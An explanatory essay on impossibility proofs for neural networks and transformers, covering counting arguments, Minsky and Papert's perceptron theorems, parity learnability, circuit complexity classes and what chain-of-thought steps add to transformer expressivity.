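# Proving limits on language models, and what to do when no theory predicts their abilities

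## What it takes to prove that a language model cannot do something

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and writes by choosing one token after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since the 1960s, people have made claims about what neural networks cannot do, some based on forecasts and others on theorems. Even a correct proof often shows much less than people say it does, and seeing the difference takes some knowledge of how the models compute and what "cannot" means in mathematics.

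A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them a little at a time to reduce the loss, which is the average error of the next-token predictions. After training, the weights stay fixed.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes step by step. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A fixed number of layers then process all positions in parallel. Within a layer, each position computes a score for itself and every position before it. The layer converts these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of these positions' vectors, an operation called attention. Each layer computes several such averages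 in parallel, each in its own attention head, and then passes each position's vector separately through a small network. The vector at the last position determines the next token.

A language model uses the same number of layers however hard the question is, so a model that must answer at once has only a fixed number of successive steps. Chain of thought relaxes this limit by letting the model write intermediate steps before its answer, with each written token becoming input for the next pass through the layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, whereas the known results for transformers without written steps confine them to a far smaller class of problems. In practice, a model also runs inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and number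 of attempts.

### Why inability is harder to show than ability

One success is enough to prove an ability if luck or a leaked answer cannot explain it, but a failure proves much less. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Another group, Project Naptime, put the same model in a different harness, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The 5% was therefore far below what the model could already do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds for this reason.

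One example is enough to prove that a system can do a task, because the claim is only that some combination of weights, prompt, tools and number of steps works. To say that the system cannot do the task is to say that every combination fails. No series of tests can cover every combination, so this claim needs a proof, and the proof needs an exact description of the systems it covers. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system in a precisely defined class can do a precisely defined task.

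"Cannot" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A function is representable if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if a training method finds such a setting from a feasible amount of data and computation. The standard example of a function that transformers can represent but fail to learn in practice is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) recounts this failure and explains that the weight settings that compute functions like parity on long inputs take up so small a region of the space of all settings that a random starting point almost certainly misses it. These results concern networks that answer without writing any intermediate steps.

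### Five kinds of sceptical argument

Most arguments against language models lack a precise class of systems or a precise task. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) restates the best-known arguments in terms of the theory of computation and sorts them by the kind of limit they are based on.

The strongest claim is that human-level language is uncomputable, meaning that no program on any computer could produce it. The physicist Roger Penrose argued along these lines from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He suggested that human thought goes beyond what a Turing machine can do. A weaker claim is that a program exists but the task is intractable, meaning that the program would need an impossible amount of time. Guerzhoy attributes this kind of claim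 to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that thinking requires solving the frame problem, which is to work out what an action leaves unchanged, and that problem is intractable in its general form.

Other sceptics accept that a fast enough program exists but doubt that training would ever produce it. This is a claim of unlearnability. Guerzhoy attributes this position, on his reading, to Yann LeCun, who argues that intelligence needs a world model, an internal picture of how the world behaves and responds, and that language models have none. A claim about representation says instead that the right weights do not exist. This is plainly true of n-gram models, an older technique that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding ones, because no such model can add two integers of arbitrary length. Guerzhoy interprets Emily Bender and colleagues as likening language models to n-grams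 when they called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021. The remaining kind of argument is that human language is not a computation, so treating it as one is a category error. Bender and Alexander Koller came close to this in 2020 when they wrote that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

Guerzhoy also distinguishes "is" from "may be" in claims about computability and tractability. An "is" claim needs a proof, while a "may be" claim is a conjecture that people can reasonably hold without one.

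His main finding is that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learnability, including some that sound like claims about what is impossible in principle. Bender and Koller, for example, noted that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not complete the prompt "Three plus five equals". They argued that no model trained purely on text could solve the problem, since such a model has no contact with the world. Its successor GPT-3 succeeded, which refuted the prediction. Contact with the world might be unnecessary given unlimited text, so their argument, which seemed to be about the nature of meaning, was in this instance a guess about how much a model could learn from a given amount of data.

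Part of the finding follows from a rule that Guerzhoy adopts at the start. When a critic says that models lack some mechanism, he treats this by default as a claim about learnability, because universal approximation theorems suggest that large enough networks can represent almost any mechanism. According to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), one such theorem from 2019 shows that large enough transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. If the critic meant that no network of a size anyone could build would have the mechanism, his rule would obscure that different claim. Still, most of these arguments are far from proof. Even those that Guerzhoy could state exactly remain unproved, usually because the science of human cognition is too undeveloped to define the task, or because the available mathematics covers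 only the hardest cases and not the ordinary ones.

### Hardest cases, long inputs and unproved premises

The relevant mathematics is computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and other resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size n. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) explains the field's central distinction between efficient and inefficient methods. A method counts as efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n², and as inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The gap between the two widens quickly as n grows. For example, searching through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate proofs of a thousand symbols would take longer than the lifetime of the stars.

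Intractability proofs usually describe the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size. A problem can be intractable in the worst case but easy on nearly every input that comes up in practice. This matters for Fodor's argument about the frame problem, because people don't solve the general problem either; they cope with everyday cases. A worst-case theorem that applies equally to people gives no reason to expect a machine to do worse than they do.

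Complexity results are also asymptotic, meaning that they concern inputs that grow without bound, and they may imply nothing about a given finite size. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is officially inefficient but would in practice beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Similarly, Kövér and colleagues prove that almost every setting of a transformer's weights fails to compute a function that returns the first bit of its input on all sufficiently long inputs. Attention averages over positions, so for almost all settings the influence of any single bit shrinks towards zero as the input lengthens, until the network can no longer separate the two answers by a fixed margin. Yet when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on the task at moderate lengths, the networks learned it reliably. The theorem guarantees failure only beyond some length, which may exceed a deployed model's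 maximum input length.

Many proofs are conditional, meaning that they depend on an unproven premise. The best-known premise is that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding them is hard, as with a Sudoku. Aaronson says that nearly all complexity theorists assume the two classes differ, and he thinks this is reasonable, but nobody has proved it. If a theorem shows that no efficient method can do a task unless P equals NP, the conclusion that no such method exists is therefore very likely but not certain.

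Guerzhoy thinks the premise is less safe to assume when the subject is human language. Suppose that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P is not NP. Evolution, a physical process, did produce them. So either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he finds the first easier to believe. The argument has a gap, because intractability describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and the Earth is one case of one size. The argument does show that anyone who calls human-level language intractable must explain how it came to exist.

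### A complete proof by counting

Some limits can be proved without relying on an unproved premise. The oldest method is counting, which goes back to a 1949 result that *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) credits to Claude Shannon. Shannon counted electrical circuits, and the same reasoning works for a language model.

Suppose the task is to compute a yes-or-no function of n bits, which assigns yes or no to every string of n zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ such strings, and each can be assigned either answer independently, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different functions. For n = 2, there are four strings and sixteen functions.

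A model of fixed design with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weights, so the weights have at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible settings. If the model always picks its most probable next token, each setting produces one answer per input and so computes at most one function. This remains true with a chain of thought of any length, because the weights and the input determine the written steps.

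Functions outnumber settings once the exponent 2ⁿ exceeds 1.6 × 10¹³. At n = 43, 2ⁿ is about 0.88 × 10¹³, so the count doesn't rule out any function. At n = 44 it is about 1.76 × 10¹³, so from that length on there are functions the model cannot compute, however it is trained. Almost every function is then out of reach, since at n = 44 the settings cover at most one function in 2^(1.59 × 10¹²). An input of 44 bits is shorter than a six-letter word in plain text.

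Prompting does not remove the limit, because even a million-token prompt from a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens adds only about 17 million bits to the count, which is negligible next to the size of the weights. A blank notepad does not help either, since the model's weights and input determine whatever it writes there. External memory that is already filled does help, because a 2.2-terabyte disk can hold the full table of answers for a 44-bit function. The model's weights take up only 2 terabytes, and most such tables have no pattern that would let them be compressed to fit.

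The counting bound is also close to the true limit. According to *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025), a plain neural network with on the order of 2ⁿ parameters can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits, and the counting bound likewise allows one more bit of input for each doubling of the parameters. The counting argument doesn't directly cover weights that are exact real numbers, because they have infinitely many settings. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) extended it to such weights for a single layer of attention by rewriting the layer's answers as the signs of polynomials and using a known limit on how many patterns of signs such polynomials can form. They conclude that almost all functions of n bits need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads, however precise the numbers.

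But the proof gives no example of a function that is out of reach. Almost all the functions it excludes are tables of answers as random as coin tosses, which no person could compute from memory and nobody wants. Finding a useful function that is provably out of reach is much harder. The course notes *Lecture 3* call strong lower bounds for concrete functions a famous open problem. According to Umans's lecture slides, *Circuit Lower Bounds*, nearly all functions need around 2ⁿ/n logic gates, but the best lower bound listed for a problem in NP is only a small multiple of n.

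The first question about any claimed impossibility is which task it concerns. It may be a task that somebody has named and wants done, or one that is only known to exist. The claim may also mean that the model fails on typical inputs, only on the hardest ones, or only on inputs beyond some unstated length.

A proof may also cover only systems that differ from real transformers. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a single attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. Their system has only that one layer and lacks the small networks that follow attention in a real transformer. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) states that its negative results for infinite-precision transformers do not carry over to finite-precision ones, or to agents that use finite-precision models. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages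 Can Transformers Express?*, traced seemingly contradictory findings about transformers to such differences in assumptions.

Finally, readers need to identify the assumptions behind the conclusion. Some, such as P not equal to NP, are stated explicitly. Others are implicit in the proof's definitions, such as its definition of learning or human-level language. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed the theorems relevant to AI and found that some were too specific to apply widely or depended on implicit assumptions.

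## The perceptron theorems of 1969

The best-known early proofs that a neural network cannot do something concern the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out what such machines can and cannot compute in *Perceptrons* (1969), which estimates that as many as a hundred groups soon took up Rosenblatt's machine. The book's theorems are correct, but it has a reputation as a great mistake because of a conjecture about larger networks, which the theorems do not cover.

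### What a perceptron computes

The input is a picture X made of n points, each black (1) or white (0). A perceptron first runs many separate tests on it. Each test, which Minsky and Papert call a predicate and write φ, looks at some of the points and returns 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each result by a weight α, adds everything up and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ

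Training adjusts the weights and the threshold, while the predicates stay fixed. If some setting gives the right answers, Rosenblatt's training procedure is guaranteed to find one eventually. A perceptron can therefore learn anything it can represent. The remaining question was what it can represent.

That question is trivial without further limits, because one predicate could compute the whole answer and the weighted sum could pass it on. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how many points each predicate can depend on. They defined the order of a task as the smallest k for which some perceptron can do the task using predicates that each depend on at most k points, with no limit on the number of predicates or the size of the weights.

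Intuition is a poor guide to order. Deciding whether a figure is convex, for example, has order at most 3. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) uses one predicate for each pair of points. Each predicate returns 1 if both points are black and their midpoint is white. The figure is convex if every predicate returns 0.

### Four inequalities and a polynomial

The smallest task that defeats a single threshold unit is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose the unit answers yes when αx₁ + βx₂ > θ. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

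- 0 and 0, answer no: 0 ≤ θ
- 1 and 0, answer yes: α > θ
- 0 and 1, answer yes: β > θ
- 1 and 1, answer no: α + β ≤ θ

Adding the second and third inequalities gives α + β > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ. Therefore α + β > θ, which contradicts the fourth inequality, so no choice of weights works.

XOR is the two-bit case of parity, which is true when the number of ones is odd. Minsky and Papert remark that inequalities of this kind are hard to handle with many variables, and they instead use symmetry to prove that parity on n bits has order n. Their proof has four steps.

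1. Suppose a perceptron computes parity with predicates that see at most k bits each. Any such predicate can be rewritten as a weighted sum of products of at most k bits. XOR, for instance, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The perceptron's total is then a weighted sum of such products, each of which is 1 only if all its bits are 1.
2. Shuffling the bits does not change the parity. If the total exceeds θ for some input, it also exceeds θ for every shuffled version of that input, and so does the average over all shuffles. The same holds for totals at or below θ. The averaged perceptron therefore still computes parity.
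3. After averaging, all products of the same number of bits have the same weight. If m of the bits are 1, the number of products of j bits that equal 1 is the number of ways to choose j things from m, which is a polynomial in m of degree j. The total is therefore a polynomial p(m) of degree at most k.
4. This polynomial must be at or below θ for m = 0, above it for m = 1, at or below it for m = 2, and so on up to m = n. Raising θ very slightly makes all these inequalities strict, so p(m) − θ changes sign n times. A polynomial of degree k has at most k roots, so k is at least n.

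At least one predicate must therefore look at every bit. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions and holds for every n. The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* give a shorter argument. If a predicate ignores some bit, flipping that bit turns every odd input into an even one without changing the predicate's result, so the predicate returns 1 on equally many odd and even inputs. If every predicate ignores some bit, the weighted sums have the same total over the odd inputs as over the even ones. But if every odd input scored above the threshold and every even one did not, the total over the odd inputs would be larger.

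However, the theorem rules out only perfect performance. The sign of a polynomial of degree n − 1 can alternate correctly as the number of ones, m, goes from 0 to n − 1, so a perceptron of order n − 1 can be right on every input except the one that is all ones. For 100 bits, a perceptron of order 20 can be right whenever the number of ones is between 40 and 60, which covers over 96% of all inputs. This construction is no more practical than a perfect solution, because it uses a separate product for each of the more than 10²⁰ groups of 20 bits. But the obstacle in that case is the size of the machine, and the theorem only limits its order.

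### Connectedness

In the book's most striking example, Minsky and Papert first prove that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each predicate depends only on points within some fixed distance of one another. They take a figure much longer than that distance, whose left and right ends can each take two forms. The figure is disconnected at first. Changing either end alone connects it, but changing both leaves it disconnected.

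No single predicate depends on both ends of the figure. Changing either end alone must raise the total above the threshold. When both ends change, the two increases add up, so the total is even higher and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same problem as XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two bits.

Perceptrons also fail to recognize connectedness when the limit is on the number of points each predicate looks at, instead of the distance between them. No fixed limit is enough for pictures of every size, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points with opposite edges joined, some predicates must each look at many hundreds of points. The contrast with convexity motivated the theory, since the two properties sound equally simple.

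### The conjecture about more layers

These proofs apply to one layer of weights on top of predicates that each depend on a limited set of points. The book also describes the Gamba perceptron, in which each predicate can depend on all the points but must be a simple threshold unit. In today's terms this is a network with one hidden layer, and the limits on order do not apply to it.

Minsky and Papert had already published a formula in 1967 that solves parity on such a machine. It builds any function of the number of ones in the input from units that test for "at least one", "at least two" and so on up to n, the number of input bits. For parity, the output adds the first unit, subtracts the second, adds the third and keeps alternating, so n hidden units are enough. With two bits, this computes XOR as "at least one" minus "at least two".

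Nobody had a good way to train the hidden units. Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion on this in their book, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's attractive features, including its learning theorem, to carry over to many layers. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem.

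O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this forecast the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was badly wrong, though Minsky and Papert had labelled it as intuition. Guerzhoy distinguishes two readings of their position. The narrow reading is that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions, which Minsky and Papert proved. The broad reading is that even networks with several layers cannot handle complex functions at any practical size. This is a claim about intractability that the book's theorems do not establish.

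### Did the book end the funding?

Neural network research shrank in the years after 1969, and many accounts attribute the decline to the book. Lehigh University's library exhibit page on it, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, credits it with making the field temporarily unpopular. Papert (1988) retold the story as a fairy tale about two sisters, one representing AI based on computer programs and the other AI modelled on the brain. The first is jealous of the second and sends him and Minsky to kill her and secure the money of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Papert admitted he was not a neutral observer.

 

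The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed people in the United States about the dispute in 1989 for his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). He concluded that the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. His later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), examines the "official" history, that researchers had to abandon the approach. He attributes this version to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and symbols and was then gaining funding and authority. Researchers interpreted the results in several ways.

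His method favours this conclusion because he assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy. The book probably hastened a decline that also had other causes, including technical ones. Minsky and Papert, who were not impartial, reported that the many perceptron projects had already given disappointing results, with machines that did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly on harder ones. A few researchers continued their work despite the decline.

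### Backpropagation and the reply of 1988

In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized backpropagation, the training method that revived the field. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The method runs an input through the network, measures the error, and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how each weight affects the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, a procedure called gradient descent. Networks trained this way solved XOR and small cases of parity. The method worked even though nobody had found the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had imagined.

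In 1989, Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved universal approximation theorems. These show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, provided it has enough hidden units. The theorems do not guarantee that a practical number of units is enough, or that training will find the right weights.

Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with the original text intact and a new prologue and epilogue. They argued that little significant had changed, and doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones. In the 1969 introduction they had already warned against experiments that ignore what happens "as soon as the small model is scaled up". Their doubt was justified for parity but wrong as a general forecast about multilayer networks, since current language models are multilayer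 networks trained by backpropagation.

### Parity as a learning problem

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes how theorists moved from asking what networks can represent to studying how training works. Parity shows why the two questions differ. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah considered a version of the parity problem in which the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of n bits, and the network must discover the subset from random examples.

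There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and the parities of any two subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. With squared error, the subset affects the gradient for a given weight only through the correlation between the correct answers and the output's sensitivity to that weight. The squares of this sensitivity's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to its mean square, much as a vector's squared coordinates add up to its squared length. For a typical subset, the informative part of the gradient is therefore smaller than the sensitivity by a factor of 2^(n/2).

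At n = 100 that factor is about 10¹⁵, and detecting such a faint signal by averaging over random examples would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ examples. Gradient descent then moves the weights in almost the same way whichever subset is correct. In experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, training succeeded with few bits, but accuracy stayed at chance with about 30.

The argument assumes random inputs and gradients of limited precision. It concerns an average over subsets, so a network designed for a particular subset may still learn it. Some other methods solve the problem easily. Each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset. Slightly more than n random examples usually determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly.

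Intermediate steps also make parity easier to learn by gradient descent. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split the parity of many bits into a sequence of two-bit parities and trained a one-layer transformer on the result of each. Each step requires finding only one pair of bits among about n²/2 possible pairs, so the gradient signal no longer shrinks exponentially. They proved that one gradient update is enough when training supplies the correct earlier steps, whereas finite-precision gradient methods need many updates without such supervision. They also proved that the model can learn efficiently while generating its own steps if additional data let it check them.

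The improvement depends on training data that include the correct intermediate parities. Whoever writes these out must already know which bits matter, so the examples reveal much of what the network had to discover in the original problem. Minsky and Papert made a similar point in 1969, when they wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

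## What a transformer can compute, with and without written steps

The first well-known limit on transformers also concerns parity. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Michael Hahn proved that no transformer with hard attention can compute parity on inputs of every length. With hard attention, each head copies the vector of the one position that scores highest. Real language models use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over positions.

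Hahn's proof fixes some input bits so that they attract the attention of the first layer. Most of what the heads attend to is then the same whatever the remaining, free bits are. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on at most c of the free bits, where c does not grow with input length. A long enough input has other free bits, and flipping one of them changes the parity but not the output.

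The same method shows that hard attention cannot check whether a string of round and square brackets nests correctly if the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. According to *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers can check brackets nested at most D deep, however long the string. Clauses nest in a similar way, but people rarely use sentences that nest more than a few levels deep.

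For soft attention the limit is weaker. Suppose every attention score lies between −B and B. The weight on any one position is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all n exponentiated scores, so it is at most e^(2B)/n. Changing one input symbol therefore changes the first layer's result at every other position by an amount of order 1/n. In the next layer, each position averages one large change, with a weight of order 1/n, and many changes of order 1/n, so its own result also changes by an amount of order 1/n. Repeating this for a fixed number of layers increases only the constant.

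Flipping one bit reverses the parity but barely changes the network's output when the input is long. If the network assigns probability 0.5 + ε to the right answer in both cases, ε must shrink like 1/n, where n is the input length. The network can still be right every time, but its loss approaches that of random guessing as n grows. The argument also assumes that no layer can magnify small differences without limit, but some versions of layer normalization, which rescales the vectors, can.

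Soft attention can therefore compute parity if the network's numbers are precise enough to register a difference of 1/n, which takes about log n bits. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists parity among the tasks that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve at this precision without written steps. To find tasks that such transformers cannot solve, theorists compare them with circuits.

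### AC0, TC0 and NC1

A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the number of steps the circuit takes if all gates at the same level work at once. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. All three classes below allow the size to grow polynomially with n.

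- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each AND or OR gate takes only two inputs.

AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because no family of AC0 circuits computes majority at every input length. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity either, but TC0 circuits can, by using majority gates to count the ones. Although TC0 circuits are shallow, they can also multiply, divide and sort. TC0 lies inside NC1, which lies inside P. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved even that TC0 differs from P.

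Definitions usually also require one simple procedure to construct every circuit in the family. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that without this requirement, a family could decide whether the nth Turing machine ever halts, with n given as a string of n ones. No program can answer this question for every n, but each circuit in an unrestricted family could have the right answer built in.

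### Why a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers without written steps. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, each number in the calculation has at most c log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. With a constant number of bits, an attention weight of 1/n would round to zero on long inputs, so no head could attend evenly to the whole input.

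The proof turns the transformer into a circuit, one operation at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the method. For a network of fixed width, it can work as follows.

1. Replace arithmetic with tables. Two numbers of c log₂ n bits have only n^(2c) possible combinations of values. A circuit can use one AND gate to recognize each combination, and an OR gate for each bit of the answer. This has constant depth and polynomial size, and it works for multiplication, division, comparison and exponentials alike.
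2. Compute the attention scores for all n² pairs of positions in parallel. Each score takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions.
3. Add up the n terms of each weighted average. A table would be exponentially large here, because all n terms together have far too many combinations. Instead, a table turns each term v, treated as a whole number of at most n^c, into v ones on n^c wires. The number of ones on all n^(c+1) wires is then the sum. For each possible total t, a majority gate with some constant inputs added can test whether at least t wires carry a one, and the largest t that passes is the answer.
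4. Divide by the total of the weights and apply the small network that follows attention, using tables again.
5. Connect the circuits for all layers. Each layer adds the same constant depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a constant depth in total.

Only step 3 needs majority gates, which is why weaker forms of attention stay within AC0. The proof holds for any weights, so it applies to every transformer of this kind, however it was trained.

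### Composing permutations of five objects

Five different cups are in a row, and each instruction in a list of n rearranges the cups in one of the 120 possible ways. The task is to find the final arrangement. Counting is enough to solve parity, where the order of the bits doesn't matter, but it isn't enough here because changing the order of the instructions can change the result. Following a chess game or running a computer program also involves keeping track of a changing state.

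The task is in NC1 because a circuit can combine the instructions in neighbouring pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the task is also one of the hardest problems in NC1, because any other NC1 problem can be rewritten as a list of such instructions.

His method represents "true" by a list whose combined effect moves all five cups round in a cycle, and "false" by a list that leaves the cups where they started. It represents "x and y" by the list for x, then the list for y, then the list that undoes x, then the list that undoes y. If x or y is false, the other's two lists cancel out and nothing moves. If both are true, the combined effect is another five-cup cycle, provided the cycles for x and y are suitably chosen. Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long, so a depth of c log₂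 n gives a length of about n^(2c), which is still polynomial. The method fails with four cups or fewer, because repeating the construction eventually gives a list that does nothing.

A TC0 circuit family for the five-cup task would therefore solve every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task at every length without written steps. Some proofs avoid this unproved premise by bounding how much information attention can pass between positions, as in work on function composition.

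The theorem is much less restrictive at the lengths people use. Suppose each instruction is one token, and a head in layer k looks back 2^(k−1) positions. The small network after attention then combines the effects at the two positions using a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Each position holds the combined effect of two instructions after the first layer, four after the second, and 1,048,576 after 20 layers. Twenty layers are therefore enough for any list that fits in a million-token prompt. The number of layers must grow with the list, but so slowly that the theorem does not rule out success for any current model with a few dozen layers. This construction does not show that training would find such weights.

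### How many written steps are enough

A model that writes intermediate steps can solve the cup problem for a list of any length with a fixed number of layers. It writes the current arrangement after each instruction, so each new token depends only on the last arrangement it wrote and the next instruction.

The gain from written steps depends on how their number grows with input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta compile the following results, which assume logarithmic precision. The results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps also assume a form of hard attention that averages evenly over all positions tied for the highest score.

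| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or at most a multiple of log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| At most a multiple of n | Every problem solvable in linear time, but none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because there are only polynomially many texts of that length. A circuit can try all of them in parallel, check which one the transformer would write, and read off its answer. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, any transformer of this kind needs more than a constant multiple of log n steps to solve the cup problem.

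With a linear number of written steps, transformers can solve the hardest problems in NC1. Huang and colleagues credit this result to Feng and colleagues (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal, and Li and colleagues (2024). Li and colleagues also showed that a two-layer transformer can simulate any polynomial-size circuit if it writes polynomially many steps, so network depth and text length are to this extent interchangeable.

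To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording its state, the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. The text doesn't contain the tape itself, so at each step attention adds up the previous moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

The amount of computation in attention limits what a transformer can do with t written steps. For an input of n tokens, each of the n + t tokens attends to all earlier ones, so the total work grows roughly as (n + t)². A problem that requires n⁴ time therefore needs at least about n² written steps. In 2025, Bavandpour and colleagues worked out more specific lower bounds for hard attention on a range of standard algorithmic problems.

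### Filler symbols and repeated layers

Written steps help a transformer by giving it more positions to calculate with and by letting later calculations use earlier results. Padding the input with meaningless symbols, such as dots, supplies only the extra positions. Without padding, attention over an input of n symbols compares about n² pairs of positions, so there is no obvious way to carry out n³ calculations in parallel.

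Svete and colleagues proved that with polynomially many filler symbols, transformers of fixed depth solve exactly the problems in AC0 if their precision is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if it is logarithmic. The results are the same for soft attention and for attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions, and wider vectors or precision above logarithmic do not change them. The proof allows the model's parameters to depend on the input length, provided that a simple procedure can construct them. Because filler symbols cannot take these transformers beyond TC0, they cannot solve the cup problem at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ.

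A looped transformer gets the successive steps by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Svete and colleagues showed that with padding, logarithmic precision and about log n repetitions, transformers match threshold circuits whose depth also grows as log n. This class contains NC1, so such a model can solve the cup problem at every length without writing intermediate steps. The weights stay the same size, but longer inputs take more time.

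### The 2026 universality result

Most earlier results show that a model could imitate any computer with some setting of its weights. In January 2026, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans) showed a stronger result, that one existing model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, can do so with the weights it has.

Researchers used a simple kind of computer called a Lag system, which works on a string of symbols. It reads the first two symbols, looks up a rule for that pair, appends one or two symbols to the end, deletes the first symbol, and repeats. They translated a known universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. An automated search found a prompt with which Llama gave the right response for all 1,857 pairs. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds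 so that the responses would always be the same.

The proof then needs no further experiment, because running any program only means applying these rules repeatedly. But Llama sees only the prompt and two symbols at a time. An ordinary program outside it moves the window along the string, calls the model, removes the end marker from each response and appends the rest to the string, which may grow without limit. This loop is necessary because a model with a limited input window has only finitely many possible states on its own. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini had established the theory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024).

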